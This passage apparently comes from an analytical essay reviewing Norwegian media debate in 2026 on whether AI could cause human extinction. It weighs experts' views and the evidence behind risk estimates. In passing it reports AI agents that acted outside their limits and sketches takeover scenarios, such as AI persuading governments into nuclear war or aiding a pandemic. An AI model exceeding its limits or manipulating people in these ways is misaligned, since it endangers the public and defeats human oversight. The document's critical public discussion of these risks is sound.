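Nyhus complained instead that people who spend their lunch discussing doomsday in 2035 have less energy left for copyright, mass surveillance and concentrated power. That is possible, but so is the opposite, since someone who comes to fear an AI company may start to ask how much power it should have. Johansson, for example, argued in October that whoever builds an extremely capable AI will keep it and use it to automate science and warfare, and that concentrating so much power tends to go badly. Strümke has a similar worry about power.

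In the digi.no article *Kan KI utslette oss?* of 17 September, Resvoll (2026) asked three experts whether AI could cause human extinction. Kristian Wold of Tryggere KI said that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility. Wold pointed to the agents that had acted outside their limits that summer, and said that such systems could do enormous damage if they became much smarter and stayed as hard to control. Asked how extinction might happen, Wold suggested a deadly virus or swarms of small drones, but called this speculation. Wold compared predicting a superintelligent machine to guessing how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would win a game, since anyone who could foresee every move would be as good as Carlsen.

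The chess comparison explains why the lack of a specific scenario is not very reassuring, but it also assumes a lot. Carlsen wants to win and starts with as many pieces as his opponent. People disagree about whether an AI system would want to defeat humanity and whether it would have any means of acting in the physical world.

Ingrid Glad, an AI researcher at the University of Oslo, started from the same ignorance but reached a different conclusion. She had gathered a group of researchers to discuss whether an AI doomsday is likely, and none of them believed that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Forskning.no's *Blir KI vår dommedag?* (2026), an article the university paid for. "I really cannot imagine how that would happen," said Glad. Johansson suggested that AI would struggle to hack nuclear weapons, because they are not connected to the internet, but could persuade people to go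 to war with one another. This scenario relies on the same finding about persuasion that Strümke used in her speech, but extends it much further, from moving a voter slightly on a tax question to talking a government into a nuclear war.

Michael Riegler, a professor of AI at Oslo Metropolitan University, did not believe in extinction either. He said that Coxon and Hubinger were working from weak and uncertain data, that estimates of the risk vary enormously, and that they often come from AI experts without training in the fields AI is supposed to threaten. A virologist, for example, may see obstacles to a global pandemic that a programmer does not. These weaknesses cast serious doubt on a figure like 10 per cent, but they also make it hard to justify replacing it with zero. Riegler thought it impossible to foresee where AI will be in ten years, and he still wanted people to take the risk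 seriously.

Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who heads a centre for AI research at the University of Agder, was less interested in the odds than in how many tasks people hand over to AI. Granmo considered this decisive because the technology has become much more powerful in a short time and is still unreliable. In Granmo's view, the risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much. Of the three, Granmo's position is closest to Strümke's, and neither assumes that machines are hostile to people. Strümke had called agents better than most students in July and warned against trusting language models in August.

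How long people have to solve this problem depends on how fast the systems improve. On 19 November, Wold (2026) argued in *Trygg KI* that nobody can count on development to slow down by itself, because a leading company had admitted that AI was speeding up its own development enough to cross the company's safety threshold. Anthropic had said that it had met its threshold, but its amended S-1 securities filing (Anthropic, November 2026) based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Wold made the acceleration sound more certain than it was, though the expectation of faster progress is still a reason for concern.

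Strümke came closest to addressing the extinction warnings on 1 October, two weeks after the Debatten broadcast, in the statement that Rognsvåg reported. She mentioned the former employees who warn of an existential threat, but did not name Coxon or say whether such warnings are right. She complained that outsiders have no independent way to find out, which resembles Riegler's question about how much of Anthropic's systems Coxon and Hubinger had been able to see. She proposed independent researchers as the remedy, but they could answer that question only if the companies gave them access.
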